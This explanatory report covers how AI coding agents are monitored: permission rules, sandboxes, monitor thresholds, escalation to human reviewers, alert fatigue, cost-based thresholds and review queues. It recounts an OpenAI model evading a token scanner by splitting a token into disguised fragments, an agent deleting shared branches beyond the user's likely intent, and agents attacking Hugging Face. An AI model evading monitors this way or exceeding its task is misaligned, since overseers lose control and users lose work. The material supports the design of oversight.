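# Escalation thresholds, alert fatigue, and blocking versus later review in the monitoring of AI agents

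## How a flagged agent action reaches a human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the commands the model writes. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, run commands in a terminal and contact other computers, sometimes for hours on a single request. Most of their actions are routine, but some can do damage, such as deleting a colleague's work, publishing a password or changing a live database. Agents act far faster than people can read, so the companies that build and use them let software judge most actions and send a few to a person. Monitoring includes the software, the people who review these actions, and those who check the record after the work is over.

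Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, the system most programmers use to track a project's history. Each programmer has a local copy of the project's files and history, and the team shares a remote copy on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local branches.

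### From proposal to verdict

The model only writes the command. The surrounding program runs it, and that program can hold the command back while something else examines it.

An agent's action is usually checked against fixed rules first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a command without asking if it matches an allow rule, asks the user to confirm it if it matches an ask rule, and blocks it if it matches a deny rule. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, whatever the model has concluded. But these rules match the text of a command, regardless of what the user wanted. The Git command for uploading new work, "git push", can also delete a remote branch, so a user who allows every command beginning with "git push" also allows that deletion.

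A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network traffic to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. An agent can typically list local branches within the sandbox, but deleting branches on the server requires network access, so under Codex's default settings the agent would have to request permission.

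Actions that the rules don't settle can go to a monitor, which is a program, often a second language model, that reads the agent's actions and judges whether each is acceptable. Unlike a text-matching rule, a monitor can compare the deletion with the user's request. It may also receive information about the agent's environment. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the monitor the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

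A single action sometimes doesn't provide enough information to judge it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked an internal model from using an authentication token, and the model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime. Each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions in one session.

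A monitor flags an action to mark it as possibly harmful. Some monitors return a number for how suspicious an action looks, and others return only yes or no. Both kinds have a threshold, the level of suspicion above which the system flags, blocks or escalates an action. In a yes-or-no monitor, the wording of the instructions sets the threshold. For example, Anthropic tells the fast first stage of its monitor to "err on the side of blocking", and a slower second stage then re-examines what the first stage caught. What happens after a flag depends on what the operator has authorized the monitor to do.

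### Allowed, blocked, escalated or logged

If the monitor allows the deletion, the command runs and removes the branches from the server. The user may never notice the check.

An automated reviewer is a monitor that can approve or deny an action in place of a human approver. When the one in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer route, such as deleting only local branches, or asks the user. A block therefore doesn't necessarily involve a person, but Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar cut-off in Codex, at three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. These limits are also thresholds, but they depend on the number of flags rather than an assessment of one action. If a Claude Code session has no user present and no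 other channel for approvals, the command stays blocked and the agent continues working.

Escalation means sending a flagged action to a person for a decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include cases where the higher authority is another agent or an automated workflow, though the original agent still waits for the answer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes as the reviewer directs. The simplest form of escalation is the permission prompt, a request for a user to approve one agent action before it runs.

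*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending people the ones that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or about which the system has low confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* bases the need for review on what the person supplies, which may be authority, judgment of the context, or a clearer statement of intent. The branch deletion needs a clearer statement of intent, because a monitor may interpret the command correctly and still lack the information to identify which branches the user meant.

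*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the message to the reviewer name the outcome at stake, ask a question answerable in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system cannot decide. For the branches, the message might state that the agent is about to delete eleven from the shared server, including three with work that nobody has merged into the main project. It would offer to delete all eleven, only the eight merged ones, or none, and recommend deleting the eight. It would explain that the system cannot decide because "old branches" could refer to the local copy. Somebody must also decide whether waiting for an answer pauses only this action, the agent's whole session, all work on the repository or every agent the organisation runs.

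Each escalation draws on a reviewer's limited attention, whether the prompt is about a harmless file or the branches. Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as alerts, most of them false, accumulate. When the alerts are permission prompts, it is usually called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats escalation as a problem of allocating limited attention as well as telling risky actions from safe ones.

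The remaining option is to let the action run and record it for later review. Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of its internal Claude Code use among its safeguards. A reviewer who finds the deletion in the record can stop the agent or order a rollback, which restores the state before the action. A rollback can recover a deleted branch if someone still has a copy of the work, but that isn't guaranteed, and Anthropic classed the deletion as irreversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a checkpoint placed after an irreversible action can only document the result.

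### Right and wrong verdicts

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful action, correctly pass a harmless one, flag a harmless one by mistake, or miss a harmful one. The table shows counts for a hypothetical case in which an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful.

| | The action is harmful | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Correct flag (8): the agent is about to delete shared branches that the user wanted to keep | False alarm (20): the user did mean the shared branches |
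| The monitor does not flag it | Miss (2): the shared branches disappear | Correct pass (970): the agent deletes a local branch it made itself |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 out of 28, or about 29%. The last two are easy to confuse. This monitor flags only about one in fifty harmless actions, but about seven in ten of its flags are false. Raising the same monitor's threshold generally leads to fewer false alarms and more misses.

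In real use, operators have to estimate how many false alarms and misses a monitor produces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests having people check flagged cases to estimate the false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate the misses. The sampling is laborious when harm is rare, since most samples will contain none. Some harm can also go undetected whatever the threshold. An automated reviewer at the edge of a sandbox receives only requests to leave it, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, concede that a model could do harm inside the sandbox. A recall figure for such a reviewer therefore covers only the actions it receives.

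The table's columns are less clear-cut than they look, because the same command can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user meant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes many such judgments as subjective, with consequences that become visible only later. Two careful reviewers could put the branch deletion in different columns.

A correct flag does not prevent harm by itself, either. If the system escalates the deletion and a tired user clicks "approve", the branches are still deleted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends also testing the people who approve actions, by inserting known-bad actions among the approval requests and counting how many they catch.

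### When the review happens and who decides

Blocking monitoring, also called synchronous monitoring, reviews an action before it runs. Asynchronous monitoring reviews it while the agent continues or after the agent has finished. Latency, the delay between an action and the verdict on it, keeps the agent waiting in blocking review and gives any damage time to spread in asynchronous review.

Who reviews an action is a separate choice from whether the action waits for review. The reviewer can be a program, the user who set the task, or someone else, such as a colleague or an engineer on call. The terms in use tend to blur this distinction. Trębacz and colleagues write of doing without "synchronous human oversight", but the review they describe is still synchronous, because the action waits while a program decides in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant",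 because the same actions need approval as before. The user may not have the final decision even after stepping in. A Codex user may approve one denied action for a retry, but the retry goes back to the automated reviewer, which can refuse again where policy forbids the override.

All six combinations occur in practice. Before an action runs in Claude Code, the user decides through permission prompts in manual mode, and a program decides in auto mode. When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, submits a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), a separate reviewer decides before the merge. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in repositories that require approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so somebody else must approve. Repository owners can also let a program make this decision. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve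 pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, under which the merge still waits for the required approvals but an automated review counts towards them.

The user, a program, or a separate reviewer can review an agent's action after it happens. In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent edits files freely and the user reviews the changes later. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, a monitor checks what the second agent did once it has finished, and attaches a warning to the report if it finds something wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI looked into an alert about agents already at work and let the test continue.

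A single intervention can combine blocking with later review. OpenAI's trajectory monitor can pause a session partway through and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The pause blocks the remaining steps, while the user reviews the earlier ones after they have run.

Both blocking and later review have drawbacks. When Copilot pushes changes, the automated jobs that test them wait by default for a person's approval, because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that the wait slows the work and lets administrators remove it. Later review lets the agent keep working but needs a time limit. CyberScoop reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. Whether that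 is soon enough depends on what an agent can do in that time, and it can delete branches in seconds.

### The two questions and the evidence

Operators of a monitoring system must decide how suspicious an action has to be before a person reviews it, and whether the action should wait for that review. These decisions affect each other, because a low threshold disrupts work more if every flag stops the agent, and a high threshold is easier to accept if someone can later find and undo actions that should have been flagged.

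Theory can show how the best threshold changes with the base rate, the severity of a harm and the cost of a reviewer's time, if someone can estimate these quantities. Tests on labelled actions measure a monitor's recall and false alarms under known conditions, but only for the kinds of harm the testers included. Experiments on people can test whether reviewers act on correct flags. Usage records from deployed agents show how often users see prompts and how they answer, but seldom whether the answer was right. Hospitals, security teams and on-call engineers have dealt with alarms for much longer, and their records can show slow changes in attention that a short experiment would miss. Incident reports can show whether a failure came from a missing flag, a dismissed alert or a late verdict, but because they mostly record failures, they can't show how often the same arrangement worked.

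## What theory says about rare harms and the alert threshold

A monitor can judge almost every action correctly and still fill a reviewer's queue with false alarms. This happens when harmful actions are rare, because even a small error rate produces many flags across a very large number of harmless actions. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating an estimate on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. If b is the base rate, r the recall and e the false-positive rate, then

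precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × e)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, whether harmful or not.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The recall and false-positive rate come from tests of an automated reviewer on labelled actions, but the base rate is invented. The monitor catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 2%. At five minutes a flag, reviewing them all takes about 340 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than forty people.

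The table gives the precision and the daily review hours for other values, with recall still at 83%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 4% | False-positive rate 0.4% | False-positive rate 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0%; 3,399 hours | 17%; 402 hours | 68%; 102 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2%; 3,340 hours | 2.0%; 340 hours | 17%; 40 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02%; 3,334 hours | 0.2%; 334 hours | 2.0%; 34 hours |

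Precision falls about as much when harm becomes ten times rarer as when the false-positive rate rises tenfold. The false-positive rate affects workload far more than the base rate does. A tenfold fall in the false-positive rate shortens the review queue from 340 hours to 40, while a tenfold fall in the base rate shortens it only to 334. Recall has little effect on precision or workload, and even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would have a precision of just 2.4%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats the size of the queue as part of the threshold decision, and argues that a percentage doesn't define a policy unless it comes with an expected number of cases for human review.

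Some common measures hide the problem. The example monitor's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is 99.6%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure for security monitoring for this reason. He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events flagged (0.4% for the example monitor), the share of flags that are false (98%), and the share of attacks missed (17%).

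### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to software that looks for break-ins in a computer system's logs. Its example is a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 break-in records in 100,000. Even if the software flags every one of these records, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flags 70% of them at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are real. With perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would by then ignore the alarms.

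He concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. In published tests, systems that flagged anything unusual had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for his requirement. Some systems that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it, though he doubted that their results would hold outside the tests. He based his view of what people would tolerate on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because he knew of no experiments on people who handle intrusion alarms.

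Later researchers accept the arithmetic but question the inputs. Axelsson himself called the unit of analysis a weak point, because he had simply assumed that ten log records made one event. For agents, the choice of unit can greatly change a monitor's precision. Suppose the 1,000,000 actions fall into 10,000 sessions of 100 actions, and the 100 harmful actions all occur in different sessions. The base rate is then 1 session in 100. A monitor that judges each session once, with the same recall and false-positive rate as before, produces 83 correct flags and about 40 false ones, for a precision of about 68%.

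But that monitor has to classify a hundred actions together as reliably as the other classifies one. If the operator merely groups the existing alerts by session, flagging any session that contains a flagged action, about a third of the harmless sessions get flagged and precision stays below 3%. Counting by incident also changes recall, since one incident may include several harmful actions and catching any of them may be enough. The monitor would almost never miss all of ten harmful actions if its misses were independent, but in practice a monitor that misclassifies the first may well misclassify the other nine.

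Erbacher's own calculation counts alerts by network packet, a very small unit. He takes a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and assumes that software wrongly flags 0.37% of them. At twelve alerts an hour per analyst, the site would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift. He acknowledges that analysis by session is less problematic. He also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. That rate is so far below the one in his calculation that his staffing figure is better read as an argument against sending packet-level verdicts to people than as a forecast of staffing needs.

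A related objection is that people can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher reports this claim but says nobody had validated it. If a reviewer could dismiss nine in ten of the example's false flags in ten seconds each, the daily queue would shrink from 340 hours to about 50.

People can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre with between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these alerts, 0.01% were true attacks, another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. Counting failed attempts as correct flags raises the precision from 0.01% to about 27%. It is similarly unclear whether an agent monitor raises a false alarm when it flags the branch deletion, because the user may have wanted it.

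An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, which set how the operator responds to a user's signals without acting on every one. In the agent example, one flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 2%, and a second, independent flag on the same action would raise it to about 81%. But two monitors built on the same language model are unlikely to be independent. Waiting is also safe only if the agent can't do the damage in the meantime.

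*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, accepts Axelsson's argument but prefers extra false alarms to missed attacks, provided that analysts are available to review the alarms. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

### The cost-based threshold

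Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action, mainly delay. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

With C = $5 and H = $50,000, the threshold is about 0.01%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general threshold that also accounts for the costs of correct decisions. Elkan stresses that it can be rational to act on an unlikely possibility, for example by refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

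At these costs, a monitor with a precision of 2% is good enough to block actions automatically, because a flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be harmful as it needs to be for blocking to be worthwhile. Over a day, the 4,000 wrong blocks cost $20,000, and the 83 correct blocks prevent $4.15 million of harm. The 17 missed actions cost $850,000, or $50,000 each, so the operator should lower the alert threshold further if that would add fewer than 10,000 wrong blocks for each extra harmful action caught. Axelsson's conclusion is therefore much stronger where a person must examine every alarm than where a program blocks actions automatically and a wrong block costs $5.

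Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human observers, states the same rule in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the action is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C / H)

The first factor is the odds against harm before anyone examines the action, and the second is the relative cost of the two mistakes. In the example they almost cancel out, so any evidence that points to harm justifies a block. If the harm would cost only $500, the evidence would have to be about 100 times more probable for a harmful action than for a harmless one. A flag from the example monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208, which exceeds both thresholds.

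The base rate appears in this version but not in the probability threshold, because p already accounts for it. When harm becomes rarer, an operator can therefore keep the same probability threshold, as long as the monitor's estimates of p fall accordingly. If the monitor gives only a raw suspicion score, the operator has to raise the cut-off.

Each threshold gives the monitor one combination of recall and false-positive rate, and plotting all of these combinations gives its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Expected loss is lowest where the slope of the curve equals the right-hand side of the likelihood-ratio rule. Raising more alerts than that adds false alarms that do more harm than the extra detections prevent. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, so getting fewer misses without more false alarms requires a better monitor.

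### When calling a person is worth the cost

A reviewer costs time and makes mistakes. Let c be the cost of a review, h the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and f the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless one. Without a review, the expected loss is p × H. A review reduces that loss by p × h × H, but adds its own cost and that of wrong refusals. Calling a person is therefore better than letting the action run when

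p × h × H > c + (1 − p) × f × C

With c = $5, H = $50,000 and no wrong refusals, the threshold is c / (h × H). If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions (h = 0.9), the threshold is about 0.011%. If h falls to 0.136, a figure from experiments on people looking for rare dangers, the threshold rises to about 0.074%. The example monitor's flags, at 2%, are still well above it. If the harm is $500, the same fall in h raises the threshold from 1.1% to 7.4%, and reviewing the monitor's flags no longer pays.

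This rule leaves out the option of blocking the action automatically. If a wrong block and a human review each cost $5, review never makes sense, because blocking costs no more and stops all of the harm. Human review is useful when a wrong block costs much more than a review, for example because it would stop a night's work.

With C = $500 and the other values unchanged, review by someone who catches 90% of harmful actions costs least when p is between about 0.011% and 9%. The operator should allow actions below that range and block those above it. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the range narrows to between 0.074% and 1.1%, so the operator should allow more of the mildly suspicious actions and block more of the very suspicious ones. For a flagged action with p = 2%, the expected cost is about $107 for review by the first reviewer, about $490 for blocking, and about $883 for review by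 the second. The operator should therefore send the action to the first reviewer, but block it if only the second is available.

Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Testing is worthwhile only between them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also uses two thresholds and has people review the cases between them, but it sets the thresholds to keep the expected number of these cases within a review budget. It assumes that reviewers always recognise harmless cases (f = 0 in the notation above).

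Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule of this kind on predictions of whether the Columbia River would become dangerously warm for salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "dangerous" if that chance exceeds 33%. They also proved that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases sent for review. In their test, the break-even accuracy for the reviewer was about 93%.

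### Severity tiers

Many organisations sort actions into severity tiers and review the higher tiers more strictly. In the cost-based rule, each tier has a different value of H. In the table, a wrong block costs $5 and the base rate is 1 in 10,000 throughout. The dollar values are illustrative.

| Possible harm | H | Block when p exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file the agent can rebuild | $50 | 9.1% | 1,000 |
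| Discarding a few hours of unsaved work | $500 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Deleting shared branches with unmerged work | $5,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Destroying a customer database that has no backup | $50,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A flag from the example monitor has a likelihood ratio of 208, which justifies a block when the harm would exceed about $240. The operator should therefore ignore flags in the lowest tier, although the monitor is equally reliable there. Tiers approximate a threshold that could change with every action. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the loss depends on the size of the payment. On his figures, a bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only if it exceeds about 23%.

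The criteria for human review in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* relate to different terms in the cost rule. Impact, irreversibility and effects outside the organisation raise H, the last because the organisation's staff may be unable to undo them. Novelty and low confidence make p harder to estimate, so they are reasons to distrust the monitor's score even when little is at stake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives tiers differently, by asking what share of an agent's actions people should review. If each unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, people should review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors in unreviewed actions can spread to later ones, some review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm per action is below the review cost. In the paper's worked figures, people should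 then review about a fifth of the actions when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and nearly all of them when it is 80% of the cost. The model doesn't include a monitor that picks out suspicious actions, so it probably overstates how much review an operator with a good monitor needs.

### What the threshold assumes

The cost-based rule only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions scored at 2% turn out to be harmful. Elkan notes that some methods rank cases well but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding the cut-off by experiment. A better ranking doesn't guarantee lower costs. In the river study, a learned estimate of the model's errors ranked them slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but the cost was 0.567 review units a day using the learned estimate and 0.416 using the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues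 note that risks near 1% had to be estimated from only 1,195 examples.

If reviewers find no harm among n actions with similar scores, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n. Confirming that the rate is below a threshold of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 reviewed actions, all harmless, for that range of scores alone.

Language models' confidence in their own work is often wrong by much larger amounts. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for a model that decides whether to act or ask a person, and prove that a consistent bias in the model's probabilities raises the expected loss. They tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the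 true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another. These models were judging their own predictions, so a separate monitor may do better or worse.

The rule also assumes that the costs are known. The threshold is nearly proportional to C / H, so an estimate of H that is ten times too low makes the threshold about ten times too high. *Oversight Has a Capacity* sets the cost of missing its most dangerous actions at 50 times that of a false alarm, and finds that its monitor should escalate almost everything. It acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result. The result also reflects its test set, in which two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. Escalating everything is far less attractive when harm is rare. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. An operator who counts the delay from a wrong block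 as a loss and the time saved by not blocking as a gain counts the same minutes twice and sets the threshold too high.

An operator can tell a monitor how much harm a missed error does compared with a check or an escalation, but the results are mixed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told AI reviewers that fully checking a draft took 27 minutes and that a missed error lost 600 minutes, so checking was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 4.5%. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and reviewers switched from one to the other near 4.5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that telling a small Qwen model that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation barely helped. The model made the better choice by that measure 62% of the time without the information and 64% with it, but 79% when it could also reason at length before deciding.

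The third assumption is that the base rate stays the same, and tests often break it by including far more harm than real use does. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, provided that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. Suppose a monitor's scores are calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful in real use, an action that scores 90% has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. Blocking it is still justified if the harm would cost $50,000, but not if it would cost $500.

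The formula doesn't help when the actions change, for example because the company gives its agents new tools. Yu and colleagues applied their method to ten other river stations, with a safeguard for data unlike the model's training data, and the safeguard sent every case to review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time.

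The base rate can depend on who labels the actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three language models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 38 unsafe and the cautious one labelled 80. Agreement among all three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but the operator still has to decide whose judgment defines harm before a probability of harm has a fixed meaning.

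Finally, the rule assumes that the agent does not adapt to the monitor. Axelsson expected attackers to vary their methods once they could study a detector. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that agents may change their behaviour when they know about an evaluation, though it does not present this as a finding. If an agent avoids whatever draws flags, as the OpenAI model did when it split a token to get it past a scanner, the monitor's recall falls while its false-positive rate stays the same.

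If recall in the example fell from 83% to 20%, reviewers would see 20 correct flags a day instead of 83, among the same 4,000 false ones. Harm would seem to have become rarer, and the operator might raise the threshold in response. Checking unflagged actions could reveal the mistake, but only about 1 in 12,000 of them would be harmful, so at five minutes per action, finding one would take around 1,000 reviewer-hours. Planting known harmful actions takes much less time, but it only measures recall for the kinds of evasion the testers have thought of.

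## What theory says about limited and tired reviewers

The cost-based threshold treats each flag separately and assumes that the reviewer is always free and always equally accurate. But flags share the same reviewers, so each extra escalation delays the flags behind it and may also leave the reviewer less able to judge them.

### Delays in the review queue

In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer clears them at an average rate of μ an hour. The mean time from a flag's arrival to its verdict is

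1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who can clear 12 flags an hour returns verdicts in 10 minutes on average when 6 flags arrive an hour, in 30 minutes at 10 flags, and in two hours at 11.5. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. Delays appear well before that point because flags arrive unevenly, and the reviewer can't use idle time to clear flags that haven't arrived yet.

Real waits may be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait for a verdict at 10 flags an hour would be 17.5 minutes. If many agents ran into the same problem at once, the burst of flags would lengthen the wait. Sharing a queue shortens the wait because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Two reviewers who together receive 20 flags an hour return verdicts in about 16 minutes on average with a shared queue, compared with 30 minutes with separate queues.

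*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building governance rules into agent systems, applies this model to several reviewers and concludes that an operator can't choose an escalation rule without also choosing a staffing level. It compares the mean wait with the time during which the action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the operator must add reviewers, escalate fewer actions, block that class of action, or deny by default. *SARC* requires the system to deny the action by default whenever no reviewer can answer in time.

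Some flags can wait longer than the limit even when the mean wait is within it. At 10 flags an hour, the mean wait before a review starts is 25 minutes, but about 31% of flags wait more than half an hour. Denying the delayed actions by default stops them from doing harm, but if only 2% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example, about 98% of the denials will be mistakes.

The queue also raises the threshold for calling a person. In the one-reviewer model, each extra flag adds μ / (μ − λ)² hours of waiting, counting its own wait and the delay to others. That is 3 hours at 10 flags an hour and 48 hours at 11.5. Suppose each hour of waiting costs $2 in delayed work. A review that takes $5 of the reviewer's time then costs $11 at the lower rate and $101 at the higher one. For a possible harm of $5,000 and a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one, the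 threshold rises from 0.11% with no queue to 0.24% at 10 flags an hour and 2.2% at 11.5. At the highest rate, flags that are correct 2% of the time are no longer worth escalating.

*Queue & AI* (2026) derives a similar effect for people who check drafts written by AI. In its model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance of an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above a threshold, which rises as the queue gets longer. If people who review AI agents behave this way, an operator who lowers the alert threshold may get less checking per flag, because the extra flags will lengthen the queue and reviewers will raise their own threshold.

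These calculations concern time and don't account for whether a reviewer's verdicts get worse as work piles up. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of escalation and backlogs, assumes that human work is perfect and constant, and identifies fatigue as the obvious addition.

### Accuracy that falls with load

Suppose a reviewer takes a day's flags in order of risk, and the first n flags contain a share 1 − e^(−n/50) of the day's harm. The first 50 therefore contain about 63% of it. Suppose also that the reviewer's hit rate, the share of harmful actions under review that the reviewer catches, is 0.9 × e^(−n/100). It's close to 90% on a day with very few flags and 33% on a day with 100. The share of all harm caught is the product:

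0.9 × e^(−n/100) × (1 − e^(−n/50))

This is about 24% at n = 20, peaks near 35% at n = 55 and falls to 12% at n = 200. All the numbers are invented, but they show how more review can catch less harm.

The peak exists because each extra flag brings a little more harm under review but lowers the hit rate on every flag that day by about 1%. When the reviewer already has 20 flags, one more increases the harm under review by about 4%, so it is worth adding. At 55 flags the increase is 1%, which only offsets the lower hit rate. At 100 flags it is 0.3%, which is less than the loss from the lower hit rate.

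The result depends heavily on how fatigue works. In the formula, a heavy day makes the reviewer worse at every flag, including the first, as might happen if someone facing 200 flags rushes from the start. A reviewer might instead start fresh and tire with each review, so that the hit rate on the kth flag is 0.9 × e^(−k/100). The table compares these two assumptions.

| Flags reviewed in the day | Reviewer never tires | Whole day's load affects every review | Reviewer tires during the day, riskiest flags first | Reviewer tires during the day, flags in random order |
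|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| 55 | 60% | 35% | 48% | 46% |
| 100 | 78% | 29% | 57% | 49% |
| 200 | 88% | 12% | 60% | 38% |

If the reviewer tires gradually and sees the riskiest flags first, there is no peak, because the extra flags come last and can't reduce attention to the earlier ones, and even an exhausted reviewer catches something. If the flags come in random order, the peak returns at about 87 flags, because the reviewer sees some dangerous actions late in the day, when tired. An operator could therefore gain a good deal by sorting the queue by risk. Sorting is easy when people review a day's record afterwards, but much harder when each agent is waiting for an answer.

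The example also assumes that every action outside the first n goes ahead. If the operator blocked those actions instead, a short review list would let less harm through, but it would stop more legitimate work.

### A simulation with agent actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* combines a reviewer who tires with a monitor's scores on its 125 coding-agent actions. Most of the actions are hard cases. 54 are ambiguous, such as installing a package, and 23 are disguised, for example by encoding a destructive command. Another 16 look alarming, though 12 of those are harmless. The author labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

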